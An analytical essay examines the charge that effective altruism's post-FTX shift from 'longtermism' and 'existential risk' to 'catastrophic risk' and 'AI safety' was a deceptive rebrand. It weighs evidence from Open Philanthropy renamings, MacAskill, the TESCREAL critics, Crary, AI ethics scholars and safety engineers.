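# Was the turn to "AI safety" and "catastrophic risk" after FTX a rebrand? The critics' charge and the evidence

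## What the charge says, and the words and events behind it

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, several organisations that work to prevent disasters from artificial intelligence (AI) began to talk less about "longtermism" and "existential risk" and more about "catastrophic risk" and "AI safety". Critics call this a rebrand. They say effective altruism, the movement behind these organisations, dropped terms that the fraud at FTX had discredited, kept the agenda they described, and let its audiences believe it was new.

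Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The new name dropped both "effective altruism" and "longtermism", although the team's web page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, still gave the former name in a single line. Some people within the movement shared the critics' suspicion. In 2023 one member cited the renaming in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum ("GCR" is short for global catastrophic risk). The author guessed that worry about public relations explained almost all of the shift, and thought a change made for that reason alone "somewhat deceptive". But the author was torn, since the new wording might well bring more people and money to preventing catastrophes.

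### The vocabulary

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it about a decade before FTX fell. Its early work was mostly on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms, as the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile history of what came next.

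The founders chose the movement's name with care. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill later explained that the group was just beginning to see the importance of marketing. Its members combined words like "effective" and "rational" with words like "altruism" and "charity", and after two months of polls and debate they had 15 finalists, including "Effective Utilitarian Community". A sceptic could see this as an early sign of a habit of marketing, but it also means that the group's attention to names can be explained without a scandal.

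The weak version of longtermism holds that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, which is close to MacAskill's definition in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. The strong version holds that it is *the* priority, overriding all others. Both rest on the same argument. If future people count as much as people alive today, and humanity could last for millions of years, then nearly everyone who could ever live is yet to be born, and even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing that future is worth a great deal. The two versions differ in how far they take this argument.

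Critics tend to attribute the strong version of longtermism to the whole movement. A critical Vice article from November 2022 quoted Émile Torres, a former longtermist, who says its central dogma is that nothing matters more than fulfilling humanity's potential. (Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later grouped longtermism with six other ideologies under the name TESCREAL.) Crary leaves open which version applies, writing of "a moral priority, if not the moral priority". The difference matters to the dispute over renaming because a person who held only the weak version gives up little by dropping the word "longtermism".

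An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Open Philanthropy used the phrase for risks that could endanger billions of people.

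Suppose a pandemic killed a tenth of the people alive, about 800 million. That would be a global catastrophe, with a higher death toll than any war or plague on record. But nine people in ten would survive, along with most farms, libraries and governments. If the survivors rebuilt, even over a century or two, the disaster would not be existential.

If the pandemic killed everyone instead of 99% of people, it would cause another 80 million deaths on top of nearly eight billion. For someone who counts only people now living, that is about one per cent worse. For a longtermist it is vastly worse, provided that the survivors would have recovered, because those 80 million people would have been the ancestors of everyone who might have come later. One of the main objections in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* was that talk of catastrophic risk mostly loses this distinction, on which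 the longtermist case depends. Existential risk also covers more than extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might kill few people and still count, because it would close off most of what humanity could have become.

Where the line falls depends partly on forecasts, and people in the movement disagree about it. In the replies to the same post, one commenter argued that a virus that spared only a few remote communities could well be existential, because a few thousand survivors would face one danger after another while they repopulated the earth. Another expected only a delay, because the survivors could still learn to read, and with most of humanity gone there would be less climate change and less chance of nuclear war.

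"AI safety" is the loosest of these terms. Broadly, it means work to prevent any harm from AI. It is also commonly used in a narrower sense, to mean work on catastrophic harm from advanced AI, which excludes most of what AI ethics researchers study, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Listeners can easily assume the broad sense when the speaker means the narrow one.

The term "AI safety" was in use long before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy made it a priority area in 2016, as Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* notes in an attack on the movement's turn from global poverty to AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* gives an account almost opposite to the rebrand charge. In this account, people who feared extinction called themselves AI safety advocates first, then switched to "AI alignment" after groups with smaller worries took up the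 name. They lost that name too and ended with "AI Notkilleveryoneism", coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of those who warn of extinction. This account is partisan and concerns one faction. Still, if "AI safety" became more prominent after 2022, the movement was returning to an old name more than inventing a new one.

These terms also refer to different kinds of things. Longtermism is a moral view, and so a reason for doing something, while existential and global catastrophic risks are dangers and AI safety is a field of work. An organisation that replaces "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risk" is now describing what it works on instead of why. It may do this to hide the reason, or because the people doing the work no longer share one.

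### FTX and the Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been connected to effective altruism since 2012, when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MacAskill recommended "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Bankman-Fried became a trader, worked for a time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and, in 2019, FTX. According to Vice, FTX's purpose from the start was to maximise the money available for longtermist causes.

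In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and that it said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. A good part of the money went to the movement's own institutions. Crary counts $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised, and about $7 million in fellowships, prizes and similar grants at these and other organisations with ties to MacAskill.

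MacAskill's book came out that summer and sold very well. The publicity included a *New Yorker* profile, a *Time* cover, an appearance on *The Daily Show* and an endorsement from Elon Musk. A term previously used mostly in Oxford and Silicon Valley was suddenly on television, about three months before the movement's most famous donor went bankrupt.

On 10 November 2022 the Future Fund's team resigned. The five members who signed the resignation statement, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy the same month. Soon afterwards Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked Bankman-Fried in an exchange of messages whether the talk about ethics had been mostly a front. Bankman-Fried replied that a lot of it had been, and that such talk was to some extent what reputations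 are made of. The exchange gave readers reason to scrutinise the language that Bankman-Fried's circle used next.

In November 2023 a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. On 28 March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison (Bloomberg Law, *Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for FTX Fraud*, 2024). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said he had stolen more than $8 billion from customers and defrauded investors of $1.7 billion and lenders of $1.3 billion (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, 2024). An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). In September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

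The prosecutors' announcement does not mention effective altruism. The movement's name suffered serious harm by association, through the grants, the friendships and the "earning to give" story that Bankman-Fried had told about the business. People soon expected the movement to try to undo the harm. By April 2023 Crary thought longtermism still well funded and "well-positioned to repair its reputation". When existing programmes began to take new names, critics could readily explain the change as an attempt at that repair.

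### Four claims in one charge

"Rebrand" packs several assertions into one word, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for the next. Taken apart, the charge is that:

1. The words changed. People and organisations in the movement moved from "longtermism" and "existential risk" towards "catastrophic risk" and "safety".
2. Reputation was the reason. They moved because FTX had damaged the old words.
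3. The aims stayed the same. The money, the research and the lobbying went on as before.
4. The movement misled its audiences. Donors, students, legislators or the public came to believe something false about what they were supporting.

A rebrand is evasive only if it meets all of these conditions. If the aims changed along with the words, the new label is accurate. If the aims stayed the same and everyone who mattered knew it, the new label is public relations, which people may dislike without calling it deceit.

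An organisation can adopt a new name for the sake of its image and keep the same aims without deceiving anyone, as Open Philanthropy did. It renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025, shortly before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It explained publicly in Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) that some people had mistaken it for an opponent of technology, that most of the programme's money still went to preventing catastrophes, and that its "core priorities remain unchanged". Its concern about its reputation had little to do with FTX, but the example shows that new words, a concern for image and an unchanged budget are not enough to prove that anybody was fooled.

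Each claim also needs different evidence. We can check whether the words changed by counting them, but to learn whether the aims changed we mostly have to look at grants and programmes, although insiders' stories can help. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, for instance, describes a retreat run by a former local effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name and kept roughly the same causes. The story is marked as fictionalised, so it is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as proof of it.

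Motive is harder to establish, because an organization can choose the same word to protect its reputation, to be accurate, or both. Open Philanthropy stopped calling its global health work "near-termist" partly because the label gave people the false idea that this work placed no value on future generations. The change was in a way image management, but it also made the description more accurate.

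The claim that audiences were misled is the most demanding of the four because it requires a particular audience, a false belief, and some reason to think that the new wording produced the belief or that the speakers relied on it. *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* offers a usable standard: it is wrong to sell people on an action for one reason when you want them to do it for another and are not open about that. A team's listing its former name on its web page is some evidence against concealment, though probably few readers would understand its significance. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a polemic against AI regulation, quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group Yudkowsky started, as saying that many people at other organisations agree with it but give "the watered-down version" in public. If that is right, it is much closer to the evidence the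 charge needs than any change of name.

A movement may also change its words because its reasons changed, a possibility the critics' version does not allow for. A donor might have begun funding AI research in 2018 for the sake of trillions of future people, thinking that dangerous systems were 50 years away. If by 2023 the same donor expects them within ten years, concern for the donor's own children is reason enough to fund the research. A donor who makes the same grants but drops the word "longtermism" isn't hiding anything, because the old word would now misstate the motive. One person who replied to the forum post said something similar, explaining that shorter forecasts for advanced AI had made "GCR" seem the better term and that an early draft of the argument for it dated from the summer of 2022, before FTX failed.

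Such an account is easy to give after the fact, so it needs a test. In the same discussion, the post's author proposed asking whether someone who gave no weight to the far future would still do more good by funding work on AI than by funding global health or animal welfare. If the answer is no, a donor who talks only about people alive today but keeps funding AI probably has another, unstated reason. Some of those who replied answered yes without hesitation, including a technical AI safety researcher who had never been a longtermist. That researcher had no longtermism to conceal, though the people who chose the names may have.

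## The TESCREAL critics: one ideology under successive names

Critics were accusing longtermists of managing their image before FTX collapsed. In *Selling "longtermism"*, published in Salon on 10 September 2022, two months before the collapse, Torres (2022) described a movement preoccupied with marketing and "brand management". Torres advised readers to trust the movement's publicity about as much as a celebrity's pitch for essential oils.

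### A milder definition of "longtermism"

Torres's best evidence is a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum in which MacAskill discussed how to define "longtermism", a term then about two years old with no settled meaning. The definitions he considered roughly match the strong and weak versions of longtermism. He thought the stronger view was probably right and at first proposed to give it the name, but he ended up giving the name to the weaker view. He wrote that many people, including policymakers and business leaders, found the weaker view attractive, and that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority.

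Torres concludes that MacAskill chose the weaker definition "essentially, for marketing reasons". That seems largely right, and MacAskill's own statement is unusually frank evidence for it. It is less clear whether the choice was deceptive. A vegan who thinks all animal farming is wrong may campaign for bigger hen cages alongside people who eat eggs. This is ordinary coalition politics as long as the vegan doesn't pretend that bigger cages are the final goal. MacAskill explained his choice on a public website, which is evidence against concealment. But Torres describes the Forum as a place for effective altruists to talk to each other, and a policymaker who read the milder definition in a newspaper would not have known that MacAskill leaned towards the stronger one.

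Torres also noticed that *What We Owe the Future* mentions digital workers but not vast populations of digital people, conscious beings living in simulated worlds. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had estimated that the Milky Way could hold some 10⁴⁵ of them. When a Reddit user asked about digital minds, MacAskill replied that he had really wanted to discuss them but had run out of space, and he linked to a paper on the subject that Bostrom had co-written. Torres guesses that he was afraid of sounding strange. Torres may be right, but MacAskill's explanation is also plausible. Torres makes a weaker claim about Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which Torres thinks Ord picked to alarm donors without making them despair. The only support for this is that the number would have suited that purpose.

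The Salon article describes the movement keeping the word "longtermism" but giving it a milder public meaning, which isn't strictly a renaming. But the article does document a habit of fitting words to audiences, and the researcher Mollie Gleiberman later studied the resulting gap between public and internal language at length. If the movement had this habit by 2019, FTX can't have created it, although the scandal may have given the movement more reason to adjust its language.

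Gebru joined the critics in Wired at the end of November 2022, under the headline "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". "Brand" can simply mean "kind" here, and she objected to the kind of AI work that the movement's donors were paying for. She described the problem the next year in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Torres. Ten years earlier, she said, people who talked about saving humanity from superintelligent machines were on the fringe of her field, and she could avoid them. Now they were at the forefront of its funding and its biggest companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Her complaint is that a faction took over her field, and it would apply even if the faction had never changed its vocabulary.

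### From eugenics to "safe AGI"

From January 2023, Torres curated a Truthdig series called *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas*. The subtitle does refer to renaming, but the renamed idea is eugenics, and longtermism is one of its new names.

The acronym TESCREAL came out of the same work. Torres proposed it while writing a paper with Gebru, because they kept having to list the same movements after the same people's names. Torres explained it to the public in June 2023 in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig, and the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym covers seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn human beings into "posthumans", who might live indefinitely. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect AI to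 improve itself until progress outruns human understanding, and cosmists look forward to spreading through the universe and re-engineering it. Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to reason better. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

The critics' argument begins with the people and funders these movements share. Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and set up an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He then helped found longtermism, so his career spans most of the movements in the acronym. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind and later helped start OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found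 Anthropic, which took a large investment from Bankman-Fried. Gebru said she and Torres combined the movements into one acronym because these people attend the same conferences and belong to each other's movements.

Gebru and Torres then trace the ideas back to eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Torres's account, the older eugenicists tried to improve the population over generations by influencing who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering promised to change people's traits directly, and transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human being. Philosophers call the modern version "liberal eugenics" because it is supposed to avoid the old coercion, but Torres doubts it would stay liberal in practice. The critics can also cite a more recent example from Bostrom's early work on existential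 risk, where he listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children than intelligent ones until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile".

In the abstract of their First Monday paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Gebru and Torres say this tradition is the root of the moral framework behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. They say the old prejudices of race, class and disability also survive in that effort.

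The critics also describe utopia and apocalypse as two halves of one belief. If AGI goes well, it gives us immortality, abundance and expansion into space, and if it goes badly, it kills everyone and the utopia is lost. Torres quotes a calculation in which Bostrom allows only a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. Even then, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point has an expected gain of 10³⁰ lives (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰). By that measure, helping the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty matters far less, and Torres fears that almost any means could seem justified. Gebru adds that the belief suits billionaires, because it asks them to save humanity from "some sort of global catastrophic risk" and to leave their treatment of their workers for later. She used that phrase in 2023 as if it were interchangeable with the movement's other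 terms.

Finally, Gebru and Torres hold that a promise of "safe AGI" has no clear content, because nobody can properly test AGI for safety without specifying what it is for, or even agreeing on what it is. An engineer can test a bridge because somebody has specified the load it must carry. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", which is no basis for a safety test. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres's summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the movement uses the language of "safety" and of benefiting humanity "to evade accountability".

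This is the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history involving Julian Huxley. It is limited, though, because evaluators already test general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, without first defining AGI. Passing such tests wouldn't prove that a model was safe in every use.

It is also the part of the paper closest to the rebrand charge, since it treats "safety" as a cover word. But the people said to be using it as cover are those trying to build AGI, and OpenAI was talking about safe and beneficial AGI years before FTX became known. Gebru and Torres mostly allege continuity, with the same people promoting the same vision since the late 1980s. They come closest to describing the reframing in a single sentence of Torres's June 2023 article, which says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had questioned the "branding" of longtermism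 while still saying that "galaxies are indeed at risk". In the conversation with Gebru, Torres remarked that there were longtermists of a sort before the word existed, who said they worked on existential risk. On that account, anyone who dropped "longtermism" after 2022 and talked about risks instead was returning to the language they had used before 2017.

### Torres on "AI safety" since 2025

Torres came closer to an outright charge of disguise in October 2025, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book calls for a halt to the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares hide a transhumanist agenda behind concern about "AI safety", and that they do want superintelligence, but only once somebody knows how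 to control it.

The evidence for this is good. In a 2024 report, the authors' research institute said that failing ever to build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and Torres finds no equally plain statement in the book. The omission doesn't much affect readers who want superintelligence stopped for now, since the book promises them that. But readers who want it stopped for good would probably want to know, before donating, that the authors hope it will eventually be built. However, the institute had published this position under its own name, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide it.

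Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using ordinary words in special senses. If *Homo sapiens* died out after creating posthuman successors, Torres would call that extinction, while Yudkowsky might say that humanity had survived, since he counts the successors as part of it. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as willing to sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed themselves. Yudkowsky added that we do not face that choice, and in another conversation he said that existing people should be free to take eternal youth and refuse the "brain upgrades". He also said that a transhumanist future "was always the point" for everyone who had been in the field a long time. This supports the critics' charge, and Yudkowsky is the person best placed to say it, but it is one man's account of what his colleagues wanted. Torres's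 case against Soares also rests heavily on Yudkowsky's statements.

Torres has since widened the attack. In a December 2025 essay, Torres called effective altruism a dangerous cult. In September 2026, in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) described Anthropic as "basically an EA organization" whose IPO would send billions of dollars to the movement. The deception Torres alleges there is mostly about how frugally the movement's leaders lived, and has little to do with vocabulary.

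Five days later, Torres (2026) took up the word "safety" itself in *AI Safety, Explained*, arguing from definitions. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002 to mean, in Torres's paraphrase, anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. AI safety researchers try to "align" superintelligence, which means ensuring it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. Torres concludes that an aligned superintelligence would bring about the utopia, and that the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly in favour of human extinction.

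The argument depends on that paraphrase. An existential catastrophe is usually defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term *potential*, and people can keep a potential without using it. If our descendants stayed on Earth with unmodified bodies but remained free to choose otherwise, they would not have suffered an existential catastrophe, even without a utopia among the stars. An engineer who has never thought about posthumans and only wants to prevent a powerful machine from killing people also has to solve much the same technical problem as someone hoping for a posthuman future. Torres is right about what several founders of the field hoped for, but that doesn't settle what "alignment" means to someone who took a job in it last year.

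### Crary's objection

Alice Crary, whose history of longtermism is among the most hostile, also has a philosophical objection that doesn't depend on that history. She had already made the core of it in *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021). Effective altruists try to judge how to do good from no particular standpoint, as if they could look at every life from outside and add up the well-being. Crary thinks we can't see what matters morally from there, because we learn it from within a life, partly through feeling and through attention to how other people live.

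This leads to her political objection, that people who look for the largest measurable gain per dollar tend to overlook institutions, whose effects are hard to measure. Longtermism, she argues, makes this worse by shifting attention from the economic arrangements behind present disasters to a remote future. But feeling and closeness also mislead us. We overlook strangers, foreigners and animals because we don't live among them, and impartial counting was meant to correct that. Crary still has a point about institutions, and longtermists who take their own arithmetic seriously have reason to worry about what it leaves out.

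Crary says little about renaming beyond her remark in 2023 that longtermism was well placed to repair its reputation, but her critique is useful for judging the reframing. A funder who stops talking about the far future and starts talking about catastrophes may have given up the astronomical numbers, which would be a real change. If the same funder still ranks causes by detached calculation and ignores the politics behind them, most of Crary's objections still apply, even if no one has lied about the change.

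### From shared ancestry to shared aims

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh answered the TESCREAL thesis in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and repeated their objection on the podcast Bungacast in 2025. Both want a left-wing futurism. They object that Gebru and Torres reason like conspiracy theorists, tying very different philosophies into one reactionary bundle and blaming it on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites.

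"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for Gebru and Torres's argument, which relies on public connections, such as those that place Bostrom and Yudkowsky under most of the seven headings. Hughes and Sennesh do better when they object that the label treats a tangle of people and ideas as one thing. Torres more or less invites this objection by asking readers to think of the ideologies as "a single entity extended across time". A single entity could change its name to escape a scandal, but nobody controls the name of a tangle of people and ideas. To show a rebrand, critics would have to identify who made the decision and for which organisation, which they can't do from the history of a movement since the 1980s.

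A movement's ancestry is also a poor guide to its aims. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and some of their methods came out of that work. Yet nobody infers that a pollster who runs a regression today shares their eugenic aims. Gebru's remark that the eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible has the same weakness because, as she says, everybody describes their own movement that way.

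Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that they don't rely on ancestry alone, since they also cite recent statements by people in these movements. But their case then depends on those statements. Bostrom's passage on fertility is evidence about Bostrom whether or not Huxley was a transhumanist. Most people who work on AI safety have made no such statement, and Huxley's views can't substitute for one.

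Torres has also defined a "TESCREAList" in several ways. A June 2023 article first defined the term as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, then as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies. By September 2026, it meant someone who accepts the worldview of Silicon Valley. A donor who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities and reads LessWrong has links to effective altruism and rationalism, and so is a TESCREAList on the loosest definition, even if they hold no view about posthumans. A critic who labels someone a TESCREAList by that definition can't then infer that they hold the beliefs required by the strictest one. The newest definition at least concerns what someone believes now, but that has to be established for each person.

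Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, makes the related objection that people who argue with each other will share some premises without sharing their beliefs. Torres puts Marc Andreessen, an investor who calls developing AI a moral obligation, in the same bundle as Yudkowsky, who would risk nuclear war to stop it. Gebru calls the two outlooks two sides of the same coin. They may be similar as visions of the distant future, but they lead to opposite policies, so somebody who knew only that a think tank was "TESCREAList" couldn't guess which way it would lobby. The rebrand charge is that an agenda stayed the same, so it requires shared policy goals as well as a shared vision.

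The critics could best answer by pointing to who holds power. Torres concedes that not every member of these movements holds the most radical views, but says that the most influential figures often do. If so, the moderation of other members wouldn't matter much, because the leaders would decide where the money went. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Gebru and Torres's First Monday paper makes a different claim, about what drives the race to build AGI. Globaia notes in its data on the TESCREAL bundle that many people working on AI are unaware of their proximity to these ideologies. A reader could accept both points and still not know why a grant-making team changed its name.

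Brennan also holds that a person can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Torres is the clearest example. Torres is no longer a longtermist but agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone. Torres doubts that such a system is near, thinks that nobody will ever be able to control one, and wants a permanent ban because *Homo sapiens* is worth keeping for its own sake. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) reports that by November 2026 this position had led to a plan for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence newly elected progressives in Congress.

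Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, shares part of Torres's diagnosis, that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to machines. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. So people who want a posthuman future and people who want to prevent one now give the same warning about extinction. A critic who hears that warning, or the words "catastrophic risk", has to ask what the speaker hopes will happen afterwards.

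## AI ethics scholars: whose meaning of "safety" prevailed

Many AI ethics researchers object to the way people use the word "safety", for reasons that have nothing to do with posthumans or FTX. Almost everyone has a stake in being safe from AI, including a man whom the police arrest because a face-recognition system matched him to the wrong photograph. Yet when politicians ask about AI safety, these researchers complain, they mostly hear about future catastrophe. Lazar and Nelson put the complaint as a question in the journal Science in 2023, in the title *AI safety on whose terms?*

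*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the example of a 2023 interview with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark answered that once we are all extinct, these other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it is equally true of any other present problem, such as cancer, and it does not show how likely extinction is or how to divide a budget.

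Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction because it implies that a biased system used by the police is not a safety problem for the people it harms. They think "ethics" is a misleading name for the other side too, because longtermism and effective altruism are also positions in ethics. They also reject the division into two opposed camps, since people in both think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and both support many of the same rules. But "safety" is the more useful label in politics, because few people will say they are against it, and whoever defines it therefore starts with an advantage.

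### The community behind the word

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community that uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense forms and sustains itself. They examined the web forums and career advice that draw people in, the community's forecasts of AI progress, its research papers and its prize competitions. They also traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

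They begin with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and starts following forum debates about the future of humanity. Later the student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Eventually the student notices that the same community is shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. In this story, a group with strong convictions recruits well and its members carry its meaning of "safety" with them, without anyone hiding or renaming anything.

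Ahmed and colleagues also say that money from the FTX Future Fund helped bring these ideas into the mainstream in 2022, and that the community was "still going strong" after the fund dissolved. On their account, Bankman-Fried's money helped spread the narrow meaning of "safety" before his disgrace gave anyone a reason to rebrand.

The study is good evidence that the community exists, but weaker evidence about how people use the term "AI safety". It draws on forums, forecasts and contests, where committed members gather, so it can't establish how many people who use the term are committed members. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, so they don't measure what the narrow meaning displaced.

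AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, is more worried about where attention and money go. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. They object that people who talk about superintelligence tend to treat its arrival as inevitable, when societies could still decide what to build. They also distrust longtermist calculations, because the probabilities of catastrophe are personal judgments, usually collected by polling experts, and because the calculations leave out rights and dignity, which can't be quantified.

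Loi and colleagues offer a good example of what such a sum can miss. Human rights violations may weaken a democracy, which may then fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may fail to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but think longtermists give it far less attention because it is harder to model. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

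Their argument about business is less convincing. They say the risk of superintelligence suits AI companies, because either the machines stay under control and the profits continue, or they escape it and profits no longer matter. But a rule that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model would cost it money long before any human extinction.

Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks are serious and that future people matter. Their complaint is about priorities, so it would hardly change if everyone in the field openly called themselves longtermists. It therefore supports the ethics scholars' case about attention and resources but provides little evidence on whether anybody used the word "safety" to conceal something. AlgorithmWatch was still writing about longtermism and effective altruism by name in September 2025, so it evidently saw the connection despite the newer vocabulary.

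### The safety engineers' older claim

Safety engineers were using the word "safety" before either AI safety researchers or AI ethics scholars. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the histories of both fields partly to safety engineering, and it traces AI safety's early focus on alignment to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Some safety engineers now say that AI companies have taken their vocabulary and stripped it of its meaning.

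Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make the most detailed version of this charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, and Khlaaf is its chief AI scientist. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established methods and terms with vaguer ones that make it easier to put AI into military systems.

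In safety engineering, somebody first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants equal to the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Engineers need that decision before they can show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays within the limit.

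Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have changed the meaning of at least three terms:

- **Safety.** To an engineer, a safe system doesn't harm people, the environment or important assets. AI researchers often mean "alignment", or whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended. A weapon that hits exactly the building its operator chose is perfectly aligned, and a great danger to the people next door.
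- **Safety case.** Traditionally this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Google DeepMind's safety framework, they say, derives its targets from the safety case, when the case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already set. It is as if a student could fix the pass mark while writing the exam.
- **Red-teaming.** In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output.

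An official who knows the older meanings may hear that a model has a safety case and assume it meets a military standard. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that such officials could approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". This supports the rebrand charge more directly than most of the critics' evidence, because it identifies an audience, a false belief and the words that could produce it. But they describe only a possible effect, and a documented example of a mistaken approval would make their argument much stronger.

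They also describe damage in the other direction, quoting US vice-president JD Vance as saying that the AI future won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They answer that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. By their account, AI researchers have moved the word "safety" so far from its original meaning that a politician can treat safety and reliability as opposed.

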